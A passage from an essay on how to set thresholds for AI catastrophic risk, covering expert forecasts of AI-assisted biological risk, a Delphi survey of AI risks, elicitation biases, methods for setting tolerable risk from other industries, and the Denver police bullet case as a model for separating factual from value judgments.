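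The study also tested the experts' knowledge of AI, and they did poorly. Most thought that AI wouldn't match the top virologists until after 2030, but the institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already matched them by April 2025. The experts gave the 1.5% risk figure while imagining a world in which AI had advanced much faster than they expected, and in which an AI with a high test score would presumably also give practical help in the laboratory. The o3 result therefore doesn't establish that the risk had already risen to 1.5%.

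Later evidence suggests that the score does not always reflect the practical help. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the result of a trial that compared novices who had LLMs with novices who had only the internet. The panel included 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median forecast was that 27% of the novices with LLMs would complete three core laboratory tasks. The actual figure was 5.2%, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

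The virologists were furthest off, with a median forecast of 40% for novices with LLMs, compared with 16% for the superforecasters. The samples were small, and statistical tests didn't clearly show that the groups differed, so this is only weak evidence that forecasting skill matters more than subject knowledge. Still, it suggests that a panel chosen only for its knowledge of viruses may not give the best probabilities.

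The same 77 people also estimated the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or cause $1 trillion in damage. Their median was 0.3%, the same as in the earlier study. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the trial's result, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them, and the median fell to 0.2%. A reader who took the virology test as the relevant condition would therefore put the risk at 1.5%, while one who relied on forecasts informed by the trial would put it at 0.2%. The two panels and their questions differed somewhat, but most of this gap probably comes from the choice of condition. The trial used models from mid-2025, so its result is weak evidence about the risk from more capable ones. When asked to imagine a repeat in which 25% of novices with LLMs succeeded and 5% of the others did, the forecasters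 gave a median of 0.7%.

### A percentage that joins deaths, money and democracy

A much larger survey asked questions whose answers depended more on value judgments. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 AI risks. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The survey had three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk in their area of expertise, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how severe they expected the harm to be over the next five years.

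The experts' estimates gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if companies and governments took no new measures. The estimates were 21.0% for misuse of AI for weapons and cyberattacks and 12.8% for false or misleading information. Even with "pragmatic" measures, five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed above 5%.

The severity scale covered ten areas of harm, and an outcome could count as catastrophic in any of them. More than a million deaths would qualify, as would a financial loss of $100 billion, a "total surveillance state" or the global collapse of democracy. So two experts who each gave a 12% chance of catastrophe might have had different events in mind, in which case the average of their estimates wouldn't be the probability of either event.

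The anchors for deaths and money are also far apart. At $10 million per death, the value the imaginary panel used, a million deaths amount to a loss of $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial anchor. A 10% chance of catastrophe could mean an expected loss of $10 billion or $1 trillion, depending on which anchor the expert had in mind. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the anchors may not be equivalent, and suggest that authoritarian lock-in might belong closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. They also report raising the financial anchor from $10 billion after a pilot, because some risks already cause more than that much damage each year. The scale doesn't specify whether a $100 billion loss has to come from a single event, so an expert could reach "catastrophic" by adding up five years of growing losses from cybercrime, which most people wouldn't call a catastrophe.

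This matters most when someone compares the percentages with a risk tolerance. Saeri and colleagues write that many risk management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. That is surely true if the catastrophe is a million deaths, but a society might accept a 10% chance of losing $100 billion in exchange for a technology that brings it far more. The percentages don't show how much of the 10% belongs to each kind of outcome.

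The study was meant to rank very different risks, which requires a common scale. Saeri and colleagues ask how many deaths would be equivalent to systematic voter suppression, and they chose their scale as the best available starting point. But a deciding body could cover the same range of harms by asking experts for a separate probability for each kind and then choosing the weights itself. This would be a lot more work for participants, who already had to rate each risk in their area of expertise in two scenarios, but it might be feasible for the handful of risks that matter most for a threshold.

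The survey's questions about responsibility have the same problem. Participants rated how responsible various groups were for addressing each risk, where "responsible" covered whether a group could act, whether it should, and whether it contributed to the harm. Each rating therefore mixed two factual questions with an ethical one. Saeri and colleagues recognise this and describe the disagreements over responsibility as largely normative, whereas better evidence could in principle resolve the disagreements over who is exposed to harm.

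### Whether the stakes shift the estimate

Careful wording can't guarantee answers free of values. An expert who considers an outcome terrible may give it a higher probability for that reason, perhaps without noticing. The philosophical argument that scientists can't avoid this is separate from the psychological evidence on whether people do it.

Elke Weber (1994), in *From Subjective Probabilities to Decision Weights*, reviewed research from several areas of psychology and concluded that people's judgments of how likely an event is and how much it matters often depend systematically on each other. This challenges the usual method in decision analysis, which treats the two judgments as separate tasks and combines the answers afterwards. Weber explained the dependence by the unequal consequences of different errors. Someone who would suffer more from underestimating a quantity than from overestimating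 it has a reason to give a high estimate. For instance, a person catching a flight may allow an hour for a drive they expect to take 40 minutes, and may say "an hour" when asked how long the drive takes.

Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Estimating the Probability of Negative Events*, tested the idea with experiments that gave participants an objective visual representation of the probability. Since everyone saw the same evidence, any effect of severity had to come from how people turned it into an estimate. Participants judged an event that people could control to be more likely when it was extremely bad than when it was closer to neutral. The results fitted Weber's explanation better than the theory that bad outcomes seem more likely. This is fairly encouraging for risk panels because it suggests the bias depends on what people think their estimate is for. But participants in a short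 experiment aren't experts who have studied a risk for years, and the effect could be weaker or stronger in a real panel.

For *Intuitive Toxicology* (1992), Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic asked members of the Society of Toxicology and members of the public about basic assumptions in judging chemical risks. The two groups differed widely, but toxicologists also disagreed sharply with one another about whether animal studies can predict a chemical's effects on people. Toxicologists in industry tended to see chemicals as more benign than those in universities and government did.

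The survey can't establish why scientists' views differed by employer. Industry may influence the scientists it employs, but people who think chemicals are mostly safe may also be more willing to work for chemical companies, and scientists in different jobs see different evidence. The survey's questions were also about general beliefs, not the probability of a particular event. Still, a chemicals regulator who recruited only from industry would probably have received different factual judgments from one who recruited only from universities. Those who recruit AI panels face a similar choice between company staff and outside critics.

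This research suggests several remedies, each with limits. If experts exaggerate because they expect their estimates to trigger precautions directly, the organisers can ask for best estimates without a safety margin and promise that the deciding body will add any margin itself. But experts who suspect that the deciding body is reckless, or in a hurry to release a model, will doubt that promise and still have reason to exaggerate.

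Organisers can also publish the estimates separately for experts with different employers and backgrounds, so readers can see whether the groups differ. In the 2025 forecasting study, the experts and the generalist forecasters gave similar answers about the effect of AI capabilities, which is some evidence that the results don't merely reflect the outlook of biosecurity specialists. The method needs enough people in each group. In the Delphi study, only nine of the participants who gave their affiliation worked at a frontier AI company, and each participant rated only some of the risks, so comparing those nine with the others would have meant little.

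Another option is to reward accuracy with a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives forecasters the best expected score when they report the probability they actually believe. Exaggerating in either direction lowers their expected score. This works well for questions that are answered soon, such as the result of a laboratory trial. For a forecast of an epidemic in 2028, the score comes late, and a single outcome is little evidence of accuracy because "no epidemic" is the most likely result whether the true probability was 0.1% or 5%.

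For questions that may never have a usable answer, researchers have tried reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts. According to the essay on existential risk, this worked as well as ordinary scoring in some real settings, such as forecasting the effects of Covid-19 policies, but when little evidence exists, forecasters may do best by staying close to an already published median. Their agreement would then be a poor sign of accuracy. The same doubt applies to the panel that predicted the laboratory trial. Its estimates of outbreak risk converged after participants learned both the trial's result and each other's forecasts, so it isn't possible to tell how much of the convergence was due to the result.

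### Are these probabilities too unreliable for policy?

Some critics would reject asking experts for probabilities at all. The essay on existential risk contends that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only by similar past events, a trusted theory, or personal judgment. Extinction from AI has no close precedent and nobody has a reliable theory of it, so only judgment remains, which the essay calls "feelings dressed up as numbers". In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022, the median AI expert put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts gave 0.25% or less, and another quarter gave 12% or more. Few participants changed their minds, despite months of discussion and payments for persuading others.

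The essay also argues that a good record on other questions doesn't help much, because it can't show whether someone overestimates the probability of rare events. It compares a perfect forecaster with one who is identical except for never giving a probability below 1%. With a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be confident of telling them apart. This number depends on the two forecasters answering different questions, so that luck affects each score separately. If they answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out, and on otherwise the same assumptions about 100,000 forecasts would be enough, or about 1,000 if every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%. Tests of that size would be demanding but not absurd, though they would still leave open whether skill at forecasting rare events in general carries over to AI.

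According to the essay, the scoring penalties are also lopsided, because under the same rule anyone who gives a probability of zero to something that then happens receives an infinitely bad score. A forecaster who is unsure has an incentive to report the mean of their range, which a few high values can pull well above what they consider most likely. The mean is still appropriate for choosing a threshold, because the expected-loss rule calls for it.

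The objection applies to some AI thresholds more than others, depending on the harm. Extinction is the hardest case, but most thresholds concern events such as epidemics and cyberattacks, which have some precedents and can be divided into steps in a risk model. Researchers can measure a few of those steps, as the laboratory trial did, and forecasters respond to the results. The essay also supports forecasting AI milestones and economic effects. But the measured steps are usually the early ones, and no trial can measure how many people will attempt an attack. The panel that predicted the trial's result also estimated the risk of an outbreak. Before the panel learned the result, the middle half of its estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. The range narrowed afterwards, though perhaps partly because the forecasters had seen one another's answers.

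The experts' known errors also go in both directions. They expected AI to reach the virologists' level about five years later than it did, and they greatly overestimated how much LLMs would help novices. The essay argues that estimates of existential risk are probably too high, because people who worry about AI are more likely to study it. The biological forecasts show no such consistent bias, so they are harder to correct just by lowering them.

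Unreliable estimates can still be good enough for some decisions. Suppose safeguards cost $200 million a year and prevent 80% of the risk from an epidemic that would kill 100,000 people. At $10 million per death, the safeguards are worthwhile if the risk is above 0.025% a year. The median expert associated AI matching top virologists with a 1.2 percentage point increase in risk, so that estimate could be almost 50 times too high and the safeguards would still be worthwhile. A decision to withhold a model that would bring $10 billion a year in benefits needs a more accurate estimate. Even if withholding it removed all of the risk, the cut-off would be 1%, so a modest error could reverse the decision. Assessors can show whether an estimate is good enough by reporting how wrong it would have to be to change the recommendation.

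A commenter on the essay argued more simply that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary either. Any decision about releasing a model implies some view of the probability, even if nobody states it.

The essay answers that the burden of proof isn't equal. It argues that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so those who want restrictions have to justify their numbers, and opponents have less to prove. It recommends policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. Many people would find the burden-of-proof argument persuasive when applied to a ban on openly released models, which would impose large costs on identifiable companies and researchers. Others would reply that people who might die in an epidemic also have a claim to protection and shouldn't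 have to wait for proof. The two sides could agree on every probability and still disagree about who bears the burden of proof, because that depends on whether they think a false alarm or a missed danger is worse.

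## Asking how much risk is tolerable

A deciding body can act on a probability of harm only once it has a tolerance to compare it with. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung found that regulators outside AI set tolerances in three main ways: looking at the risks people already accept, copying other industries, and weighing costs against benefits. Psychologists and decision analysts have also developed ways of questioning people about risk. The methods can give tolerances that differ by factors of thousands or more.

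### Risks that people already live with

In *Social benefit versus technological risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed inferring how much risk society tolerates from its behaviour. He assumed that society had found a roughly optimal balance between risks and benefits by trial and error, so death rates from existing activities would show what people accept. He concluded that people accept about 1,000 times as much risk from voluntary activities as from involuntary ones, and that the accepted risk rises with roughly the cube of the benefit, so people would accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

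Regulators have used versions of this method. Koessler and colleagues report that the British safety regulator reviewed the risks of common activities such as driving, while the American nuclear regulator compared nuclear power with coal, which supplies the same benefit. Starr counted about four deaths a year for each conventional power station of a million kilowatts. A regulator who treated that toll as accepted could require a nuclear station of the same size to cause no more deaths.

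The method's advantage is that people's behaviour has real consequences for them, unlike their answers to a survey. But it is hard to apply to mass death. Driving kills roughly 40,000 people a year in the United States. If the same risk to each person were tolerable from AI, the country would tolerate 40 attacks a year that each killed 1,000 people, which hardly anyone would accept. Dividing by Starr's factor of 1,000, because the victims of an attack haven't volunteered, reduces the tolerable risk to about a 4% chance of one such attack each year. The answer depends almost entirely on a correction factor that Starr estimated from activities quite unlike AI.

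People may also live with a risk because they don't know about it or have no alternative. A miner who takes a dangerous job in a town with no other employer hasn't shown that the danger is acceptable. Society also hasn't had a long period of trial and error with frontier AI from which anyone could infer an accepted balance of risks and benefits.

### Asking people directly

In *How safe is safe enough?* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and colleagues instead asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to judge the existing risk, the acceptable risk and the benefit of 30 activities and technologies. The participants generally considered current risks too high, which counts against Starr's assumption that people accept existing risks. Their judgments of existing risk bore little systematic relation to their judgments of benefit, but the risk they called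 acceptable tended to rise with the benefit.

A sample of 76 civic volunteers doesn't represent a country's population. More generally, if a question doesn't mention the downsides of reducing risk, respondents can ask for less risk without having to weigh them.

Some recent surveys about AI do present respondents with trade-offs. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, describes a 2025 survey of 933 Australians that he helped to run. In that survey, 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to reduce the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support even a 50-year delay. Half would refuse a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years.

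These answers come closer to measuring risk tolerance than most AI polling, but they don't show how much risk people would accept. Someone who would wait ten years to reach a 0.5% risk may still find 0.5% far too high. The half who refused a 1% risk might accept 0.1%, or might refuse any risk at all. Researchers could find out by offering the same benefits at lower and lower risks (1%, 0.1%, 0.01% and so on) and recording the first risk each respondent accepts. Respondents who accept none of them want a red line, so averaging their answers with everyone else's would make no sense.

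Other polls measure opinions less closely related to risk tolerance. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% of 3,008 registered American voters thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, while only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. Political priorities are a poor guide to tolerance here, because voters who expect extinction but don't prioritize AI seem more likely to doubt that politicians can do anything about it, or not to have thought hard about their answer, than to be content with probable extinction.

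Asking people whether AI's risks outweigh its benefits wouldn't show how much risk they would tolerate either, because the answer mixes factual and value judgments. A respondent could say yes because they think disaster is likely, because they think even a small chance of it is too much, or because they expect few benefits.

Academic surveys often use rating scales, which are useful for comparing applications of AI but not for setting a limit. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) used the method that Fischhoff's group helped to develop, applying it to 71 brief statements about what AI might do in the next decade. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026) asked people about a scenario in which generative AI helps to resolve legal conflicts. Respondents rated the severity of its risks at 3.02 out of 5 on average, a figure that nobody can convert into a yearly probability.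 They then explained in their own words why they would or wouldn't accept the risks, which can show whether they considered the benefits at all.

The choice of respondents also affects the result. *Support for AI Development* (2024) asked people how willing they were to take risks in general, on a scale from 0 to 10. Support for developing AI was about 0.2 points higher for each extra point on that scale. A panel of entrepreneurs would therefore probably state a higher tolerance than a panel chosen at random, even if both believed the same forecasts.

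### Copying another industry

In Noetel's survey, 94% of respondents wanted AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Thompson, a co-author of the Delphi study of 272 experts, made a similar comparison in MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), saying that a 10% chance of catastrophe would be intolerable in nuclear power and aviation. According to Koessler and colleagues, most regulators seem to have set their own limits by reviewing and copying those of other industries or countries. Copying limits is quick and lets a new industry draw on an older industry's long experience.

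A risk limit has to state its units. The American standard for aircraft permits one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year completes 30 million flight-hours, so the standard permits 0.03 such failures a year, or a yearly chance of about 3%. If an AI company tried to copy this standard by adopting "one in a billion" as a yearly limit for all its models together, its limit would be about 30 million times stricter than the fleet's.

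Noetel's comparison has a related problem, because he describes a small chance of an enormous disaster as if it were a steady toll. He puts aviation's toll at about 150 deaths a year and the risk from AI at 4,000 times that, or 600,000 deaths a year, which he likens to five airliners crashing every day. But the forecasts he cites give a 2% to 12% chance of a catastrophe by 2100. The two kinds of risk can have the same average number of deaths, but many people would tolerate them differently.

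A copied limit must also match the scope of the risk it is applied to. American space launch regulators once had separate limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. They replaced these with a single limit of about 100 in a million for all three combined, which left the permitted total roughly unchanged. Applying the old debris limit to the whole launch would have been more than three times too strict. The period a limit covers matters too. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a 12-month limit would suit companies' yearly planning, but it would miss a biological weapon that took several years to develop.

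Lists of limits can also be unreliable. Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, put the American limit on a large release of radioactivity from a reactor at one in a million per year. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, a forum post compiled with help from a language model, puts it at one in 100,000. The two figures may be based on different definitions of a large release. Someone who copied either without checking could be wrong by a factor of ten.

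Anyone who copies an existing limit still has to choose which regulator to copy, even after getting the units, scope and figures right. Many regulators agree on a limit of one in a million a year for the death of any given individual, but they agree much less about accidents that kill 1,000 people. The British and Swiss limits for such accidents differ by a factor of 100,000. The lower levels at which the two bodies call the risk acceptable differ by the same factor, at one in a million a year for the British body and one in 100 billion a year for the Swiss. The table also includes the Dutch limit for nuclear accidents and the 2.5% cut-off that the imaginary panel reached when it gave no extra weight to mass death.

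| Limit | Highest yearly probability of 1,000 deaths | Expected deaths a year at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Imaginary AI panel | 1 in 40 | 25 |
| British, transport of dangerous substances | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 |
| Swiss, fixed installations and tunnels | 1 in 1 billion | 0.000001 |
| Dutch, nuclear accidents | 1 in 1 billion | 0.000001 |

The panel would have to value each death at $2.5 billion instead of $10 million to reach the British limit without changing its other figures. To reach the Swiss limit, it would have to use $250 trillion, more than the world economy produces in a year. Swiss officials presumably don't value a death that highly. A regulator can set a very strict limit if most sites can meet it cheaply, and a limit on tunnels and fixed installations covers much less than a limit on a model with users all over the world. Still, the AI panel could not determine by measurement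 which row of the table to follow.

The Dutch limit also reflects a view that large accidents should be restricted more tightly than their expected deaths alone would justify. It allows an accident that kills 10 × N people a yearly probability of at most 10^-5/N^2. When N is 1, the accident kills 10 people and the limit is one in 100,000, so the expected toll is 0.0001 deaths a year. When N is 100, the accident kills 1,000 people and the limit is one in a billion, so the expected toll is 0.000001 deaths a year, a hundredth of that for the smaller accident. A regulator who cared only about expected deaths would have set the limit for the larger accident at one in 10 million.

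Koessler and colleagues describe the permitted probability as falling exponentially, but it falls with the square of N, so a tenfold rise in N always divides it by 100. An exponential rule would be far more severe. If the probability halved each time N rose by one, the limit for 1,000 deaths would be about 10^-35 a year, which no reactor could be shown to meet. The exponent of 2 is also a choice. An exponent of 1 would give all expected deaths equal weight, regardless of the size of the accident, while an exponent of 3 would express even greater aversion to large accidents.

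### Costs, benefits and three trade-offs

Few regulators seem to have derived their limits from a systematic cost-benefit analysis. Koessler and colleagues name the maritime industry as an exception. Its regulators estimated aviation's revenue per death, treating revenue as a measure of benefit, and applied the same ratio to ships. They chose aviation for its good statistics and excellent safety record. If aviation had one death for every $5 billion of revenue (an invented figure), a class of ships earning $20 billion a year would be allowed up to four deaths a year.

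Applied to AI, the method would produce odd results, partly because revenue omits benefits such as scientific advances. It would also allow a developer that doubled its prices without losing customers to cause twice as many deaths. A developer that gave its model away would have no revenue and so would be allowed no deaths, however useful the model was. The maritime method also borrows its tolerance from aviation, so someone must still decide whose tolerance to copy.

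Koessler and colleagues nevertheless think that AI may need cost-benefit analysis, because perhaps no other industry offers comparable benefits. They identify three trade-offs that such an analysis requires. These are value judgments that affect the cut-off formula, but a deciding body can ask about each one directly.

The central trade-off is between harms and benefits. Greater benefits justify a more lenient limit, but someone has to decide which benefits count and how to compare, for example, faster drug discovery with more disinformation. Safety guidance often instructs companies to ignore benefits once a risk is above the unacceptable level. Otherwise a company could reopen the question each time a profitable model exceeded that level. Koessler and colleagues interpret this guidance as advice about applying a limit, and argue that whoever sets the limit should always consider benefits.

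A deciding body also has to decide how much weight to give the cost of reducing a risk. It could set a more lenient limit where safeguards are expensive, but many industries use two limits instead. A risk above the upper limit is unacceptable whatever it would cost to reduce, and a risk below the lower limit is broadly acceptable. Between the two, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which usually means adding safeguards until the cost of more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. For a member of the public near a British nuclear plant, the upper limit is a yearly risk of death of one in 10,000 and the lower limit is one in a million.

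This keeps cost out of the upper limit, but officials must still make a large value judgment about what counts as "grossly disproportionate". One official might require a company to spend $20 million to prevent an expected death, and another $100 million. Critics have called the principle vague and said it stifles innovation. As Behrens and Özcan point out, British nuclear regulators have to judge each site individually, so a similar regime for AI would need officials who could assess each model's safeguards in detail.

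The remaining trade-off is how cautious to be under uncertainty. Estimates of harm, benefit and cost will all be wrong to some degree, so the deciding body has to say how many false alarms it would accept to avoid one missed danger. The imaginary panel, for example, accepted up to 50 restrictions for each attack prevented.

### Swing weighting

People find it difficult to answer "what is a life worth?", and their answers often mean little, so decision analysts ask them to compare specific changes instead. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976) sets out the theory and shows how to turn such comparisons into weights. Lathrop notes in *Evaluating Technological Risk* that decision analysis can also include people's attitudes towards risk.

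In swing weighting, one of the simpler techniques, the organisers list the outcomes a decision could affect, with the worst and best level of each. Here is an invented example for a model that could help with weapons.

| Outcome in a year | Worst | Best | Points from one panellist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 20 | 0 | 100 |
| Biologists who lose access | 10,000 | 0 | 60 |
| Cost to the developer | $200 million | $0 | 40 |

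The panellist imagines all three outcomes at their worst and chooses the one they would most want to move to its best level. This panellist chooses deaths, so the swing that prevents 20 deaths gets 100 points. Restoring access for 10,000 biologists seems 60% as valuable to them, so it gets 60 points, and saving the developer $200 million seems 40% as valuable, so it gets 40.

The organisers can now work out what the panellist would tolerate. Each expected death is worth 5 points. Suppose that safeguards prevent 80% of the deaths, cost the developer $100 million and leave 3,000 biologists without access. The safeguards lose 20 points for the cost and 18 for the lost access. They are worthwhile if they gain more than these 38 points by preventing deaths, so free release would have to cause more than 9.5 expected deaths a year. The panellist would therefore tolerate up to a 0.95% chance per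 year of an attack that kills 1,000 people.

The points also imply a dollar value for a death. If $200 million is worth 40 points and a death is worth 5, the panellist values a death at $25 million, two and a half times the $10 million that the imaginary panel used. The organisers should tell the panellist this and ask whether they want to change anything. Some will lower the points for deaths, and others will decide that $10 million was too low.

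The most serious weakness is that people tend to score an outcome by its name instead of by the size of the swing. If the worst case were two expected deaths instead of 20, the same panellist should give that swing 10 points. Someone who thinks "nothing matters more than lives" may still give it 100, which raises the implied price to $250 million per death and cuts the tolerance to 0.095% a year. Whoever draws up the table can therefore shift the answer tenfold by choosing a different worst case. Repeating the questions with different ranges reveals the problem but makes the exercise longer.

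*How to Choose a Threshold for an Evaluation Metric* (2024) found little literature on identifying anyone's tolerance for AI risk. It suggests presenting people with hypothetical trade-offs between a model's accuracy and its potential errors, then fitting a curve to their answers to measure how averse to risk they are. The paper only sketches this method, and does so for errors in particular applications, not for mass death.

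### Why stated tolerances are unstable

All of these questions assume that people have a tolerance to report. Cole and Withey (1981), in *Perspectives on Risk Perceptions*, reviewed methods for identifying a "socially acceptable" level of risk and doubted that these would work. Psychologists have found several reasons for doubt.

Wording alone can reverse a preference. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that was expected to kill 600. When the certain option was described as saving 200 people, 72% preferred it to a gamble with the same average result. When it was described as 400 people dying, only 22% did. If the Australian question had been about raising the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 95% to 99.5%, rather than reducing the risk from 5% to 0.5%, support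 for a ten-year delay would probably have been lower.

The choice between relative and absolute figures can also affect how tolerable a risk seems. If a model raises a yearly risk from 0.01% to 0.02%, saying that it doubles the risk sounds alarming, while saying that it adds 0.01 percentage points sounds harmless. Koessler and colleagues recommend absolute figures, and point out that a 5% rise in heart attack deaths means far more additional deaths than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

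Paul Slovic argued in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people often have no settled preference before they are asked, so they form one from whatever the question makes prominent. Few members of the public have considered what yearly probability they would accept of an attack that kills 1,000 people. A respondent who is first asked about 10% and works downwards may stop at a higher figure than one who starts at one in a million and works upwards.

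Others refuse to answer the question. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock et al., 2000) describes a study in which participants read about a hospital administrator who had to choose between saving a child's life and saving the hospital a million dollars. They thought worse of him if he deliberated for a long time, even when he chose the child. A panellist who expects that reaction has good reason to avoid being seen putting a price on a death.

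Defenders of elicitation can reasonably reply that a verdict is not arbitrary just because jurors formed their views during the trial, provided that they heard the evidence and had time to argue about it. By the same reasoning, a tolerance formed over a weekend of discussion deserves more weight than one given in 20 seconds to an online survey. Organisers can also put the same choice to people in both frames, show them where their answers conflict and let them revise. If the conflict remains, the organisers can report a range.

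A rough range for tolerable risk may be enough to set a threshold. With the worried estimates, the imaginary panel kept the same capability threshold for any cut-off from 0.5% to just under 3%, so it would not have mattered if a respondent's answers varied between 1% and 2%. Answers that varied between 0.1% and 10% would have been a problem, but value judgments are not the only judgments that vary this much. Forecasters' estimates of the risk of an outbreak have varied even more widely.

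Refusing to trade lives for money is harder to deal with because it can mean two things. Some people object only to using money as the measure, and may be willing to compare lives with lives, for example by saying how many deaths from delayed medicines they would accept to prevent one death in an attack. Others reject the comparison in any units, and if pressed for a number would give one they don't believe. The organisers should record their refusal as support for a red line. But a deciding body that sets no limit because people won't name one is still trading lives for money.

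## Procedures that collect the two kinds of judgment separately

Different people can supply the probabilities and the tolerances, but someone still has to keep their answers separate until they are combined. The best-known attempt to do this concerned police ammunition in Denver.

### The Denver bullet dispute

In the mid-1970s many American police forces had doubts about their standard ammunition, a round-nosed lead bullet. The Denver police decided in 1974 to replace theirs because they thought it had too little stopping effectiveness, meaning the ability to incapacitate people before they can fire back. The police chief recommended a hollow-point bullet, claiming that it flattened on impact, so it was better at stopping a suspect and less likely to penetrate deeply or ricochet. The American Civil Liberties Union and minority groups replied that hollow-points were outlawed "dum-dum" bullets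 that caused worse injuries.

Public hearings followed, and both sides called on ballistics experts for support. The psychologist Kenneth Hammond and his colleague Leonard Adelman described the case in *Science, Values, and Human Judgment* (1976). They thought the argument was stuck because everyone was debating which bullet to buy, a question that mixes what a police bullet should accomplish with how particular bullets behave. Policymakers and ballistics experts had each ended up making judgments that the other group was better qualified to make.

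Hammond and Adelman gave each group a separate task. They first established which qualities of a bullet mattered to the policymakers: stopping effectiveness, the chance of serious injury and the danger to bystanders. Officials and members of the public then rated hypothetical bullets that differed in these qualities, which required no knowledge of real ammunition. A statistical method called regression can show from each person's ratings how much weight they give each quality. If someone's ratings rise steeply with stopping effectiveness and hardly change with the chance of injury, that person gives stopping effectiveness much more weight than injury.

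The ballistics experts scored real bullets on the same three qualities and had no part in setting the weights. Hammond and Adelman then multiplied each score by its weight and added up the results. The scores in this example are invented, and a higher number is always better:

| | Standard bullet | Bullet A | Bullet B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping effectiveness | 40 | 80 | 50 |
| Avoiding serious injury | 30 | 40 | 60 |
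| Safety of bystanders | 30 | 40 | 60 |
| Total with weights of 60%, 20% and 20% | 36 | 64 | 54 |
| Total with equal weights | 33 | 53 | 57 |
| Total with weights of 20%, 40% and 40% | 32 | 48 | 58 |

Someone who cares most about stopping effectiveness would choose bullet A, and someone who cares most about injuries and bystanders would choose bullet B. Since both are using the same scores, they can see that they disagree about values.

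The real calculation gave the three qualities equal weight. It identified a bullet that had greater stopping effectiveness than the one in use and was less likely to cause serious injury or endanger bystanders. The police department and the city council accepted the new bullet, and the police began using it.

Part of the original conflict seems to have come from a factual mistake, the assumption that a bullet better at stopping suspects had to injure them more severely. According to the experts' ratings, stopping effectiveness depended largely on the width of the entry wound, while danger to bystanders depended largely on how far the bullet penetrated. A new bullet could therefore stop suspects more effectively than the old one and also be less dangerous to bystanders.

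This also made the value judgment much easier. Anyone who gave some weight to each quality would prefer the new bullet to the old one, just as all three sets of weights in the table put A and B ahead of the standard bullet. The exact weights mattered only for choosing among the bullets that beat the old one. If every gain in stopping effectiveness had meant worse injuries, the dispute in Denver might have continued, though with better information.

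Giving every quality equal weight is also a value judgment. In Denver, the experts' ratings for injury and danger to bystanders rose and fell almost exactly together, so equal weights gave two-thirds of the total to two qualities that barely differed in practice. In the invented example, bullet B wins by 57 to 53 with equal weights. If the organisers merge its last two qualities into one and give that half the total weight, bullet A wins by 60 to 55. Counting both qualities makes sense for someone who cares about suspects and bystanders separately, but it counts the same concern twice for someone who only wants bullets to penetrate less. An AI panel would have a similar problem if it listed deaths, overwhelmed hospitals and economic losses from the same epidemic as three separate harms.

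Denver is a single case with no comparison group, and the people who reported it had designed the procedure. The outcome is good evidence that separating the judgments can help end a dispute, but not that the bullet performed on the street as the experts predicted.

Bullets are also much easier to assess than AI models. There were only three qualities to score, and researchers could test ammunition by firing it. The American Rifleman, a shooting magazine, described tests at the Ballistics Research Laboratories that recorded a bullet's velocity, its deformation and the wound channel in the same firings. The researchers still had to define instant incapacitation. They counted a suspect as incapacitated only if he could no longer threaten the officer with a hand-held weapon, and they excluded pain as a cause.

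Nobody can run a comparable test of whether an AI model will lead to an epidemic, because the result depends on attackers who may change their plans. The company may also replace the model before anyone finishes studying it, whereas a bullet's properties stay the same from year to year. AI decisions rarely offer an option that is better in every respect, because safeguards that block dangerous uses usually block some useful ones.

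Even for bullets, three qualities didn't cover everything people might care about. When a police department in the Midwest debated hollow-points, it also considered how the decision would affect its relations with the community, which ballistics tests can't measure. The list of qualities for a general-purpose AI model would be far longer.

In a short article, Hammond (1980) complained that people often confuse facts with values in disputes over technology and waste technical expertise. He blamed a lack of philosophical rather than technical competence in policymaking.

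### The science court and a dispute over power lines

The experts in Denver only had to score bullets, but in many disputes the experts are opponents who don't agree on which factual questions to ask. In 1967 the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed an institution for such cases, later known as the science court. Experts from each side would argue before scientists who had no stake in the dispute. These judges would publish their findings on the facts and leave the policy decision to others.

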